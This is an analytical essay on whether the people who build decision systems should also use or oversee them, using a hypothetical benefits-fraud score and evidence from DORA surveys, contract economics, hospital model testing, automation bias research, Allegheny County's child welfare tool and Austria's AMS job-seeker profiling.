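Keeping these steps apart makes it harder to push a bad change through, but it gives nobody a reason to look for evidence against one. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues for assigning someone that job. In its model, an organisation does better when one agent looks for the case for a decision and another looks for the case against it than when one agent does both. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends the model.

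In the benefits office, the head can lower the threshold, raise it or leave it alone. Many wrong claims scoring just under 80 would be evidence for lowering it, and many correct claims scoring just over 80 would be evidence for raising it. A move is justified only if evidence turns up on one side and not the other. If it turns up on both sides or neither, the threshold stays where it is. Looking for either kind of evidence takes an agent effort worth K and succeeds with probability x.

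The head can't verify how hard anyone has looked for evidence or write a contract that pays for the evidence itself, so she can only make pay depend on the final decision. Suppose she promises one analyst a bonus if the threshold changes. Once the analyst has evidence for lowering it, she has no reason to keep looking, because evidence for raising it would cancel out the first finding and she would lose the bonus. Paying the analyst when the threshold stays the same doesn't help, since she could earn that money by doing nothing.

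With two agents, the head can promise one a bonus if the threshold falls and the other a bonus if it rises. Each is paid only if her own search succeeds and the other's fails, which has probability x(1 − x). A bonus of

K / (x(1 − x))

therefore just covers the effort. A single analyst who had to commit to both searches in advance would need a larger one. Her chance of the bonus is x with one search and 2x(1 − x) with two, so the second search adds only x(1 − 2x), and the bonus must be at least

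K / (x(1 − 2x)).

If K is €1,000 and x is 0.4, each of the two agents needs a bonus of about €4,170 and receives it 24 percent of the time, so the office pays €2,000 on average for both searches. The single analyst needs a bonus of €12,500 and receives it 48 percent of the time, so the office pays her €6,000 on average for the same work. If x is one half or more, no bonus will make her do both searches.

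These results rest on the strong assumptions that agents respond only to pay and effort and that they can neither forge nor conceal evidence. The assumption about concealment is the least realistic for builders, who can often conceal a fault, although that is arguably another reason to have an opponent looking for it. The restriction on contracts seems to matter less. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the model, finds that partisan agents cost less than impartial ones even when contracts can reward the information provided.

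The model doesn't require the builder and the user to be different people. An analyst could argue for a change and an investigator against it, or the reverse, or two analysts could take opposite sides. It does require a decision maker who wants the right answer, so it won't help if the head of the office has a hit-rate target too.

Beniers and colleagues show that if both agents search at once and one succeeds early, the other can no longer win and will stop looking, unless the organisation also pays the agents when things are left as they are. The organisation can avoid that payment by having one agent search first and the other respond, as when a spending ministry submits its budget and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. But then the decision takes longer, or the agents collect less information.

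### What outside approval costs

The main objection to adding approval steps is that they cause delay. The best-known evidence for this objection comes from DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery. In 2019 it reported that teams were worse at delivering software when a senior manager or a change advisory board outside the team had to approve their changes. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of releases that need immediate repair. DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release changes in large batches, which are riskier. Board members may also be too far removed from a change to understand its implications.

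DORA relies mainly on surveys in which people who work in technology describe their own teams. Nearly 5,000 people answered the survey for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) between 13 June and 21 July. The researchers combine answers to related questions into scores, then compare respondents who differ in one practice but are alike on the other traits the researchers account for. A survey taken at one time can't establish what would happen if a particular team abolished its board. In 2025, DORA chose to describe its results as comparisons rather than effects, to avoid "false assurances that we understand the underlying causal structure".

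Causation could also run the other way. DORA notes that organisations often respond to unstable software by adding approvals, so boards may be more common where the software was already fragile. This would make boards look less useful than they are.

The change fail rate is also a poor measure of the harm that conflicts of interest do. It counts a release as a failure if someone has to intervene immediately, for instance to undo it. A threshold of 75 would count as a success because it would go live without trouble, even though it would put 180 more people with correct claims under investigation every month. DORA's finding is a good reason not to rely on a board to catch programming errors like the income comparison, but it is much less relevant to whether someone without a stake should approve the threshold.

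DORA takes segregation of duties to mean that someone other than the author must approve a change, and it keeps that requirement. It recommends that a colleague give the approval during ordinary development, with automated tests to catch faults early. The board would help teams coordinate, and would give its view on business decisions that involve a trade-off and need approval at a higher level.

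In the benefits office, a second analyst would then check the line of code that sets the threshold to 75, and the head of the office would decide whether it should be 75 at all. This division seems sensible because the second analyst understands the code well enough to judge whether it is correct, but she probably shares the targets of the code's author, which makes her a poor judge of whether the threshold should change.

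### When AI writes the changes

Peer review is quick only while reviewers can keep up with the volume of changes. In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25 percent increase in AI adoption went with a 1.5 percent fall in throughput (the speed and volume of changes) and a 7.2 percent rise in instability (failed releases and unplanned releases to fix incidents). In DORA's 2025 survey, people who used AI more reported higher throughput but also reported more instability. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the gains were "not a huge improvement" but decidedly an improvement.

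DORA tested whether teams can tolerate more failures when AI helps them make repairs faster. It found no sign that AI adoption weakened the link between instability and outcomes such as burnout and poorer products. Thirty percent of respondents had little or no trust in AI-generated code, so people presumably still have to read it.

Software build and test records suggest a similar problem. CircleCI, which runs builds and tests for software teams, analysed 28 million runs for its 2026 report. According to Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, the median team's activity rose by 15 percent on the branches where developers prepare changes, but fell by 7 percent on the main branch, which receives the finished work. Only 70.8 percent of runs on the main branch succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. Both firms sell services to teams with this problem, and the figures cover all changes, not only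 those AI wrote.

In *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), DORA calls the time developers spend reviewing generated code a "verification tax" and warns that code can pile up waiting for manual security reviews. The document is mostly a planning framework, not a new survey, but Pogorelec (2026), in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, describes a JetBrains survey in which teams reported pressure on reviews. In the conference talk *AI is an Amplifier*, Harvey (2026) included code reviews among the bottlenecks that engineering leaders must move beyond. This conflicts somewhat with DORA's earlier advice, which relied on those reviews to satisfy segregation of duties.

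The benefits office could save time by reviewing low-stakes changes less, and DORA advises against treating all changes alike. Automated tests may be enough for a change that loads the claim files faster. But a new threshold or address rule changes who is investigated, so someone other than the author should still read it, even if an AI agent wrote every line. An analyst who tells an agent to make such a change should count as its author, because she decided what to ask for and wants the result. If she also reviews the agent's code, she controls the proposal, the code and the review.

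## What builders learn by using their own system

If the analysts in the benefits office also work through files, the office loses some protection against abuse, but the analysts learn things about the score that would be hard to learn otherwise. Suppose an analyst opens ten files that the income rule has flagged, and six belong to self-employed people whose tax records are a year out of date. She knows which line of code to check, and to distrust the income comparison for all other self-employed claimants until she fixes it. An investigator with the same ten files would see six people whose incomes had changed, and might take months to suspect the rule. The analyst has also lost a morning to her own mistake, which may prompt her to fix it faster than a colleague's complaint would.

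### "You build it, you run it"

The slogan for this argument comes from Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, who used it in *A Conversation with Werner Vogels* (2006), an interview with the computer scientist Jim Gray. Amazon's website started as a single large program in which many teams' work was so entangled that nobody clearly owned any part of it. The company split it into hundreds of services, such as the one that shows a product's sales rank, and gave each service a team that decided what it should do, built it and kept it running. Vogels said that developers elsewhere handed finished software to an operations department and forgot about it. Amazon's developers dealt with the running software and its customers every day, which he said greatly improved quality.

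In practice, "you run it" meant being on call. In *ACM Queue*, a post on the blog of Amazon's cloud business, Barr describes how a new developer might receive a pager and a link to the on-call schedule on her first day. She quickly learns what can go wrong with her team's servers, because the pager wakes her when it does. After fixing a fault or two, she realises that small changes to the code would stop them from recurring and that, in Barr's words, you can "code yourself into a good night's sleep". She also learns to write log messages that explain what happened, since she may have to read them at three in the morning.

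Other companies adopted versions of the practice. Netflix says that in 2012 its teams passed faults back and forth when investigating them, and it later had developers operate what they built. Flickr kept a separate operations team, which answered the pager and called a developer only when it was stuck. O'Reilly's *On-call Developers* notes that even the chance of a call gave developers a strong incentive to prevent faults and to equip the operations team to fix them. Increment's *Who owns on-call?* reports that at DigitalOcean, a cloud company, developers were on call for their own services and operations staff for the interactions between services. That division makes sense, because there may be no single builder responsible for a fault between two services.

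The evidence for this is mostly testimony. Vogels gave no figures for the gain in quality, and Amazon changed the structure of its software along with the duties of its developers, so either change could have helped. *Werner Vogels: You build it; you run it* reproduces a comment in which he also admitted that running one's own software is "painful at times". Humanitec's *You build it you run it*, a software vendor's newsletter, argues that the rule suited a smaller Amazon with simpler technology, and that it overloads and burns out developers in a large modern firm. But size can't be the whole problem, because AWS's *Provide teams ownership of the entire value stream for their product* still recommends the rule, and Google's *On-Call* says that many of its developer teams are on call for their own services. Google's chapter also discusses questions from teams that ignore many of their alerts,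 and developers who have stopped reading their alerts learn little from being on call.

A bigger difficulty for the benefits office is that an analyst can run the system without using it. An analyst on call will find out if the program crashes overnight and leaves the investigators with an empty list. But if the address rule fills the list with people whose claims are correct, the program is still running normally and the analyst isn't paged. The office could set an alert for any group of claimants whose flagged claims nearly always turn out to be correct, but someone would have to think of grouping claimants by how often they move. The analyst has to open the files to learn about the problem with the address rule the way Barr's developer learns about a failing server.

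### Who gains from a better design

Barr's developer repairs the cause of a fault because she would otherwise lose sleep when it recurred. Economists have studied the same incentive in public building projects, where a government can hire one firm to build a prison and another to run it, or hire one firm for both.

Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, assumes that no contract covers every detail, which leaves the builder some freedom. It can spend an amount i on a better building that is also cheaper to run. It can also spend an amount e on changes that cut running costs at the expense of quality. Hart's example is an electric fence that lets the prison employ fewer guards but isn't what the government had in mind. The benefit to society, B, and the running cost, C, are then

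B = B₀ + β(i) − b(e)

C = C₀ − γ(i) − c(e)

where B₀ and C₀ are the values for the most basic prison, and the other terms are the effects of the builder's spending. A firm that only builds, for a fixed price P₀, earns P₀ − i − e. It therefore spends nothing on either. A firm that builds and runs the prison for a price P earns

P − C − i − e

and spends on each until the last euro saves exactly one euro in running costs. It spends more on the useful improvement than the separate builder does, though still too little, because it ignores the benefit to society, β(i). It also spends money on e, when in Hart's model the best amount would be zero.

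Suppose the city hires a contractor to build the benefits score, and either the same firm or another to run the investigations. Detailed logging would cost the builder €40,000 and save the operator €100,000 in time spent tracing errors. A firm that does both jobs installs the logging and saves €60,000 overall. A separate builder leaves it out unless the contract requires it, because the operator would get the savings.

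The standard design also includes an appeals check, which stops the program from suspending a payment while the claimant's appeal is pending. Dropping the check would save the operator €30,000 and cost claimants €80,000. In this case the joined firm has a reason to do harm because it would keep the €30,000, while a separate builder would gain nothing and so leaves the check in place.

The table adds up the gains and losses for everyone involved, compared with a system that has the appeals check but no logging.

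| What the contract requires | One firm builds and operates | Separate firms |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | +€10,000 | €0 |
| Logging | +€10,000 | +€60,000 |
| The appeals check | +€60,000 | €0 |
| Both | +€60,000 | +€60,000 |

Hart likewise concludes that separating the jobs is better when the client can specify the building well but not the service, and that joining them is better when the reverse is true. He suggests, with some hesitation, that prisons and schools fit the first case and hospitals the second.

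This helps explain why the Amazon rule may not transfer to a benefits office. Amazon can measure whether a page loads and whether customers find what they want, so it will soon notice if a team cuts corners on its service. A city can easily require a log of every score, but it would struggle to write a contract that guarantees fair treatment of claimants. That favours separation, or at least means someone outside a joined team should control the appeals check. But a good scoring model is also hard to specify in advance, and Hart's rule doesn't settle the matter if a contract can't specify either the system or the service.

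Separating the builder from the operator removes the temptation to leave out the check only if the builder doesn't take orders from the operator. If the investigations department commissions the score, it can ask the analysts to leave the check out. Separate builders are also probably less indifferent to operators than they are in the model. In *An Empirical Study of Architecting for Continuous Delivery and Deployment* (2018), 62 of 91 survey respondents said they organised logs and performance data to help the operations team make decisions. A builder who wants the next contract or takes pride in the work may install the logging anyway.

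#### When a better design makes more work

Logging makes a system easier to run, but some improvements make it harder. *To build or not to build* (Martimort and Pouyet, 2008) argues that where the client can pay for results, the same firm should build and run a project if a better design lowers running costs, and separate firms should if it doesn't. An earlier version, *Build It or Not*, works through the reasoning. The client can't see how hard the builder works, only the quality of the result, which also depends on luck. The client can offer a bonus for quality, but a larger bonus makes the builder's income depend more on luck, and a cautious firm will want compensation for that risk.

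Suppose a builder needs to earn at least €10 per unit of quality before it will put in the effort the client wants. A firm that only builds needs the whole €10 as a bonus. Now suppose each unit of quality also cuts running costs by €5, and the operator keeps 80 percent of any saving. A firm that both builds and operates the system already earns €4 per unit from the saving, so a bonus of €6 is enough. If each unit raised running costs by €5 instead, that firm would lose €4 per unit and need a bonus of €14. In the model, the compensation a firm needs for the risk of relying on a bonus grows with the square of the bonus. The firm that does both jobs therefore needs 36 percent as much compensation as the separate builder when quality lowers running costs, and 196 percent as much when it raises them.

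In the benefits office, a screen that requires investigators to write down their reasons before suspending a payment might improve decisions, but it would add ten minutes to many files. Analysts who also work on files would build the logging quickly but could put off the screen for years.

Placing both jobs under one director may not be enough to get the benefits of combining them. Greco (2012), in *Imperfect Bundling in Public-Private Partnerships*, models a builder and an operator who form a joint company but keep their own interests, and finds that a partnership is worthwhile in fewer cases than if they acted as one. Two departments with separate budgets are in much the same position. If the savings from logging go to the investigations budget, the analysts' manager still has a reason to leave logging out.

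These are theoretical results about firms motivated by money, and Hart calls his model extremely preliminary. Staff in a public office rarely keep the money they save. Hart describes earlier work with Shleifer and Vishny in which government employees have little incentive to innovate or cut corners, because their employer can take the gains without rewarding them. If so, an in-house team would have weaker incentives than a contractor to do either, though its workload would still give it some incentive to do both.

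### Hospitals that build their own models

US hospitals provide some evidence that organisations check systems more carefully when they build them themselves. Hospitals use predictive models to estimate, for example, which patients will deteriorate or miss an appointment, and they get these models from their electronic health records supplier, other companies or their own staff. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 65 percent of the hospitals used such models. Of these, 61 percent had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent had tested them for bias. Hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to do both kinds of test.

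Testing on local data matters because a model can do well where its builders trained it and badly elsewhere. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives the example of a model that the records company Epic built for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an outside test, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, far below its advertised performance.

It is unclear how much more likely the builders were to test. Fierce Healthcare and *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025), the University of Minnesota's announcement of the research, give only the direction of the association. The comparison is also between hospitals, not models. Fifty-four percent of the hospitals that used models had developed some themselves, but 79 percent had some from their records supplier, so many had both. A hospital with one model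 of its own and nine bought ones counts as a builder, even if it tests only the bought ones.

Nong and colleagues thought this was probably because building and testing require similar expertise. If so, a hospital that hires statisticians will do more of both, and making a hospital build a model without hiring anyone would not improve its testing. Money may also matter. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that testing was more common in hospitals with high operating margins and in those belonging to a multi-hospital system. Hospitals with these characteristics also build more. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that system members in the 2025 survey were 43 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to develop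 their own predictive models, with other characteristics held equal. Having an operating margin in the top fifth was associated with a 15-point increase. Larger hospitals were not clearly more likely to build predictive models once the analysis accounted for the other characteristics.

Wealth alone could create a large gap in testing between hospitals that build models and those that don't. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 percent of rich hospitals and 40 percent of poor ones test their models, whether or not they build any. Suppose also that three quarters of the rich hospitals and a quarter of the poor ones build models. If there are equally many rich and poor hospitals, 70 percent of the builders test their models, compared with 50 percent of the others, even though building has no effect on testing.

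Changes over time also suggest that hospitals can improve their testing without building more. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6 percent in 2023 to 70.7 percent in 2024. For bias, it rose from 45 to 56.9 percent. The share with self-developed models did not rise over the same period, and was 48 percent in 2024 according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025). Among for-profit hospitals in the survey, it fell from 83 to 43 percent, yet the share testing most or all of their models for accuracy fell only from 85 to 83 percent. A few large chains probably changed their answers, so this isn't a clean experiment, but these hospitals don't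 seem to have been testing because they were building.

#### What "self-developed" means

In 2025, 69 percent of hospitals used predictive AI and 77 percent used generative AI, which produces new text such as a summary of a patient's chart. Fifty-five percent of the hospitals using predictive AI and 29 percent of those using generative AI had self-developed tools. But Richwine and colleagues think "self-developed" most likely refers to commercial models that hospitals have modified, for example by writing instructions for them.

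Two cases show how much the label could cover. UC Davis Health developed its own model to predict which patients would go to an emergency department or be hospitalised in the next 12 months. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, its researchers compared the predictions with actual outcomes across ethnicities, genders and neighbourhoods. The hospital system in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* only partly built its model. A vendor chose the structure and inputs, and the hospitals trained the model on about 250,000 of their own patient encounters. Staff there would know a great deal about the data but less about why the vendor chose those inputs. Some respondents may not know how to classify such a model, or any model. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0 percent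 in 2023 to 16.8 percent in 2024.

When a hospital builds its own model, the builders and users are usually still in separate units, because the data scientists who program the model seldom work on the wards. The surveys therefore can't show whether a nurse who built a model would notice more of its errors. They also record whether hospitals say they tested their models, not how well they did so, and MedTech Dive notes that hospitals may have overstated their testing. A hospital that tests its own model is also judging its own work, and Healthcare Innovation (2025) quotes the researchers' observation that self-developed models were outside the scope of federal regulation.

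### Tools that staff build for themselves

The roles of builder and user overlap most when someone builds a tool for her own work, like the investigator who ranks her files with a script. She might add a column for the landlord's name after noticing that one housing association always fills in the rent form wrongly. A central IT department would probably never get round to such a request, but she can add the column over lunch, see that afternoon whether it helps, and delete it if it doesn't.

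She no longer needs to know how to program, because she can describe the tool to an AI coding agent and have it write the code. A hospital does something similar when it writes instructions for a commercial model and calls the result self-developed.

The tool fits well because she builds it around cases she knows, but she also tends to test it on those cases. Nobody else has to approve it, and small chances of error add up. If she writes a spreadsheet with 200 formulas and gets each one right 99.5 percent of the time, an invented rate, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is wrong. If she then checks every formula and catches 63 percent of the errors, as Panko's students did when they worked alone, there is still a 31 percent chance that an error remains. A careful person might do better, but a spreadsheet that has worked for months can still contain a mistake.

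An investigator who has an agent write her script may lose the builder's main advantage, which is knowing how the tool works. If she had written it herself, she would know, for example, that it treats a blank tax field as zero. If the agent made that choice and she can't read the code, she will find out only when a strange result turns up. She is still better off than the user of a bought system, because she can have the script changed within minutes. But asking the agent to review its own work is a poor substitute for understanding the code.

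A sensible precaution is for the builder to work out the answers for a dozen claims by hand, including a few unusual ones, and compare them with the tool's answers after every change. This matters more once colleagues start using the tool, because they may not know it was meant for only one person's files. If the builder then changes jobs, the colleagues are left using the tool without the person who built it.

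### Builders are unusual users

Amazon's developers ran their own services, but the company also used customer service work to teach them what customers needed. Vogels said that many employees, including technologists, had to spend time with customer service every two years, answering emails and listening to calls. They learned that a typical customer might be a grandmother at a library computer, trying to buy something from her grandson's wish list. An engineer who used the site every day could easily miss what confused her.

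The benefits score could confuse people in a similar way. An investigator might reasonably take a score of 80 to mean that a claim has an 80 percent chance of being wrong, when only 30 percent of claims that score 80 or more are wrong. The analysts who built the score would never make this mistake, so they could use it for years without finding out that others do. The hospitals' retrained sepsis model could be misread in the same way, because its scores run from 0 to 100 but a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent risk. AI companies that use their own models can also miss the difficulties other users have, because their staff know unusually well how to phrase a request.

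Builders are also good at working around faults, which can leave the faults unrepaired. Suppose an analyst loses two minutes to a fault in her system on each of 20 files a month, and a proper repair would take her ten hours. Counting only her own time, she would need 15 months to recover those hours, so she may well keep using the workaround. If five other investigators each lose as much time as she does, the office would recover the hours in two and a half months. Using the system exposes her to some of the effects of its faults, but not to the time her colleagues lose or to any harm to claimants.

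An analyst may also see too few files to notice a fault. Suppose a fault affects 1 percent of the 500 files that the score selects each month, and two analysts take 20 files each. The chance that either of them sees an affected file that month is only one in three, and an analyst who does will probably see just one and attribute the problem to an unusual claimant. Their chances are worse if they choose the files themselves and leave the messy ones to the investigators. An office that wants its analysts to learn from casework should assign them files at random, and occasionally have them sit beside a new investigator without explaining how the score works.

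## What users who did not build the system can notice

The investigators open all 500 files the score selects each month, so they come across far more of its mistakes than an analyst who reviews 20, but recognising those mistakes is harder. To see that the address rule has wrongly flagged a claim, an investigator has to know something the program doesn't, for instance that the claimant's leases ran out. If she also knows how the score tends to fail, a fourth frequent mover in one week will make her suspect the score as well as the claimants. She needs enough time to read the file, and the authority to close it if she concludes the score is wrong.

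Users who did not build the system tend to know the cases but not how the score fails. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, describe the person who oversees an employment service's algorithm as an expert on the labour market but not on automated decisions. She may also not know what her superiors want from the system. If they want to encourage certain groups to retrain, a recommendation that looks like a waste of money may be deliberate, and overruling it would defeat its purpose.

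Users depend on managers and the implementer for time and authority, however the office divides building from use. Users often lose time. Adensamer and colleagues report that employers expect faster decisions once a system is in place, although staff must now also check its suggestions, often without training for it. If an office relies on its investigators to catch errors but raises their quota from 25 files a week to 40, they will probably catch fewer errors than it expects.

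### Automation bias and inattention

A user who has the information, time and authority to overrule a wrong output may still accept it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. An investigator might see a score of 94, find a trivial discrepancy in the rent and treat the discrepancy as confirmation. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. An investigator might hear a claimant mention a second flat and not follow it up because the claimant's score is only 12.

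Inattention, which psychologists call complacency, is a failure to watch a system closely enough. It is most likely when a person has nothing to do until something goes wrong. An employee who has seen a green light on the same screen every morning for two years may not notice that last night's run skipped a thousand claims. The system made no bad recommendation for her to accept. But the investigator with the score of 94 may read every page of the file and still give the score too much weight. If she is already reading that carefully, telling her to concentrate won't help much.

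The two problems often occur together. In an early laboratory experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave participants a system that advised them on diagnosing faults. It worked well at first and then gave wrong advice. Adensamer and colleagues report that all the participants were somewhat complacent, because they did not gather information efficiently, and that errors of commission occurred where complacency was high.

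More recent experiments show that the size of the effect depends on who is checking and how much work it takes to disagree. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants identified something on their own, received advice from an AI system, and could then change their answer. The researchers counted a case as automation bias if someone abandoned an initial answer to follow wrong advice. The rate was 9.0 percent in one group (143 cases) and 3.9 percent in the other (20 cases), so results from one group may not predict how an office's own staff will behave. Having participants answer before they saw the advice may have kept both rates down. The experiment did not test errors of omission.

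The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. The first result is useful to an implementer, who can't easily change what investigators think of AI but can make rejecting a score as quick as accepting it.

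Laboratory results may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of this bias and four without. Five of the nine hired people through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks to make judgments such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These participants had no stake in the answer and good reason to hurry. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and the evidence was much weaker in studies of such experts that did find bias. Thirteen studies are too few to settle the matter, particularly since most of those that found bias also asked for predictions, which are harder to check than a diagnosis.

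### A fault in a child welfare score

A fault in a screening tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test of what professionals notice when they use a system on real cases. Call workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on public records about everyone involved in a report. One model estimated the chance that the authorities would remove a child from home, and another the chance that someone would report the child again. The tool converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the worker the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool also labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave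 it uninvestigated.

Some of the tool's live database queries wrongly returned zero, so a parent's history could be missing from the calculation. Most of the scores on the workers' screens were right or nearly right, but some were too low and others too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores the workers should have seen and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017. They excluded cases that the law required the county to investigate and cases with an investigation already open, which left 11,802 reports.

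| What the worker saw | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| A mandatory label, right or wrong | 66% |
| A mandatory label that should not have been there | 57% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Any other score of 11 to 15 | about 30% |

Workers overruled 34 percent of all mandatory labels. They overruled 43 percent of the wrong ones, so the rate for correct ones was somewhat below 34 percent. They did much better with scores that were too low. Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score the screen showed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

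The investigations suggest that the workers were right about these families. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county went on to provide services in more than half of those whose score was too low and in 15 percent of the others. Scores that were too high affected the workers' decisions less, except at the top of the scale.

The workers did take the tool into account. After its introduction, they still investigated about 45 percent of reports overall, but among reports with a correct removal score of at least 18, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

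The workers had information from the call itself, which the tool lacked. They could also look up a family's history in the county's data system, which still held the correct information when the tool had read a zero. And they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the extra information and the earlier experience both probably helped, but they could not test this because they were analysing past decisions. They wonder whether staff who had always worked with the score would do as well.

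The call workers may not have suspected that anything was wrong with the tool. Someone who reads a family's history and forms her own view will disagree with the score more often when it is wrong. Her disagreement may be enough to protect a child, but it doesn't reveal the fault. The tool showed only a number, without its inputs or reasons, so a worwho disagreed could easily assume that she had learned something on the call that was missing from the model's data. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that they might also have trusted this convenient summary and stopped opening the original records.

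### When overruling makes things worse

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, is much more pessimistic about users. The paper examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that all 41 assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that most of the evidence contradicts this.

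Some of this evidence comes from professionals at work. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrule recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green acknowledges that the Allegheny workers overrode many errors, but cites another study in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse.

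A user who overrules a system can introduce errors as well as remove them. Suppose a share p of a system's yes-or-no outputs is wrong, and the user overrules a share h of the wrong ones and a share f of the right ones. Overruling reduces the total number of errors only if

p × h > (1 − p) × f

If 10 percent of a system's outputs are wrong, a user must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one, or she will overrule at least as many right outputs as wrong ones. This gets harder as the system becomes more accurate.

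The Allegheny figures for mandatory labels look less impressive by this standard. Unless about 40 percent of the labels were wrong, most of the ones workers overruled were correct. Workers may still have had good reason to overrule them, because the score measured only risk, and a worker might know that someone had investigated the family recently. The county didn't expect its staff to follow the score every time. But the low scores are better evidence of the workers' judgement, because investigations supported their decisions in those cases.

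Green's more general objection is that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. This is a good argument against expecting a call worker to improve on a sound score, but it is weaker when the score rests on faulty data. A call worker doesn't need to predict better than the model to doubt a score of 3 for a family with a long history of serious reports. Likewise, an investigator who sees the same salary on a claim and in the tax records has good reason to doubt a score calculated as if the two differed, even if she is worse than the program at predicting which claims are wrong.

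Green wants agencies to submit evidence that their form of oversight works for public review before they adopt an algorithm. Training alone has not eliminated automation bias, but asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion can improve the result. The benefits office could hide the score until an investigator has recorded her first impression of the file. She would still know that the program had selected the file, so the office would have to mix in some randomly chosen claims to get an independent opinion.

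### The Austrian employment service

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to give its advisers full authority to overrule a computer model, but left them little time to do so. A contractor, Synthesis, built the model the advisers would use. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) explains that the model sorted job seekers into three groups. People in the top group had more than a 66 percent chance of at least three months' work in the next seven months. Those in the bottom group had less than a 25 percent chance of at least six months' work in the next two years. The AMS intended to concentrate its spending on the middle group, so someone who was wrongly classified could miss out on a training course.

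The advisers would have known a good deal about job seekers that the model did not use. It took no account of motivation, addiction, debt or housing, according to a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). AMS's *Arbeitsmarktchancen*, a script for answering job seekers' questions, has advisers say that their own assessment always counts for more than the computer's and that the model is right about 80 percent of the time.

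But advisers had to do more work to disagree with a classification than to agree with it. The AMS expected them to tell job seekers why they had overruled it. Advisers who agreed also had to explain the result, but the computer gave them the two factors that had influenced it most. They could read these out, while an adviser who disagreed had to work out her own reasons. Appointments were already short, and the AMS hoped the system would make its work more efficient.

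Allhutter and Mager (2021), in *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit?*, concluded that advisers were likely to adopt the score uncritically. The experiment with 2,784 participants gives this some support, since participants corrected fewer errors when doing so took more effort. The AMS had issued instructions and run training courses to stop advisers from accepting the score unquestioningly, but these would not have given advisers more time in appointments to question it.

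The system was never used nationwide, so no one can say how often advisers would have overruled it. The Austrian data protection authority banned it in August 2020, a few months before it was due to become mandatory. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that a court found the system lawful in September 2025, partly because advisers could override it. By then the AMS had deleted its data and abandoned the project, and almost all of the roughly €2.5 million invested in it was lost, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

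The court's reasoning shows that advisers were allowed to disagree, but not that they would have done so often or well. If a fifth of the classifications were wrong, an adviser would have reduced the number of errors only if she overruled wrong classifications at more than four times the rate of right ones. She would also have had few chances to learn from experience, because she might have had to wait two years to find out whether a classification was correct. By then, the support she had chosen could have changed the outcome. The Allegheny workers had an easier task in this respect, because the correct information was already in the records when they made their decisions.

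### Would builders oversee better?

A builder who reviewed individual cases would know better where to look for errors. Allhutter and colleagues found that the AMS wanted reliable predictions for the top and bottom groups, and preferred classification errors to accumulate in the middle one. Anyone who had set the model's cut-off points would know to be more suspicious of a middle classification than of a top or bottom one, but an adviser who had heard only that the model was right about 80 percent of the time would not know this. In Allegheny County, the programmer who wrote the database queries might have recognised an unexpected zero as a failed query, but only if she had compared the tool's inputs with the records.

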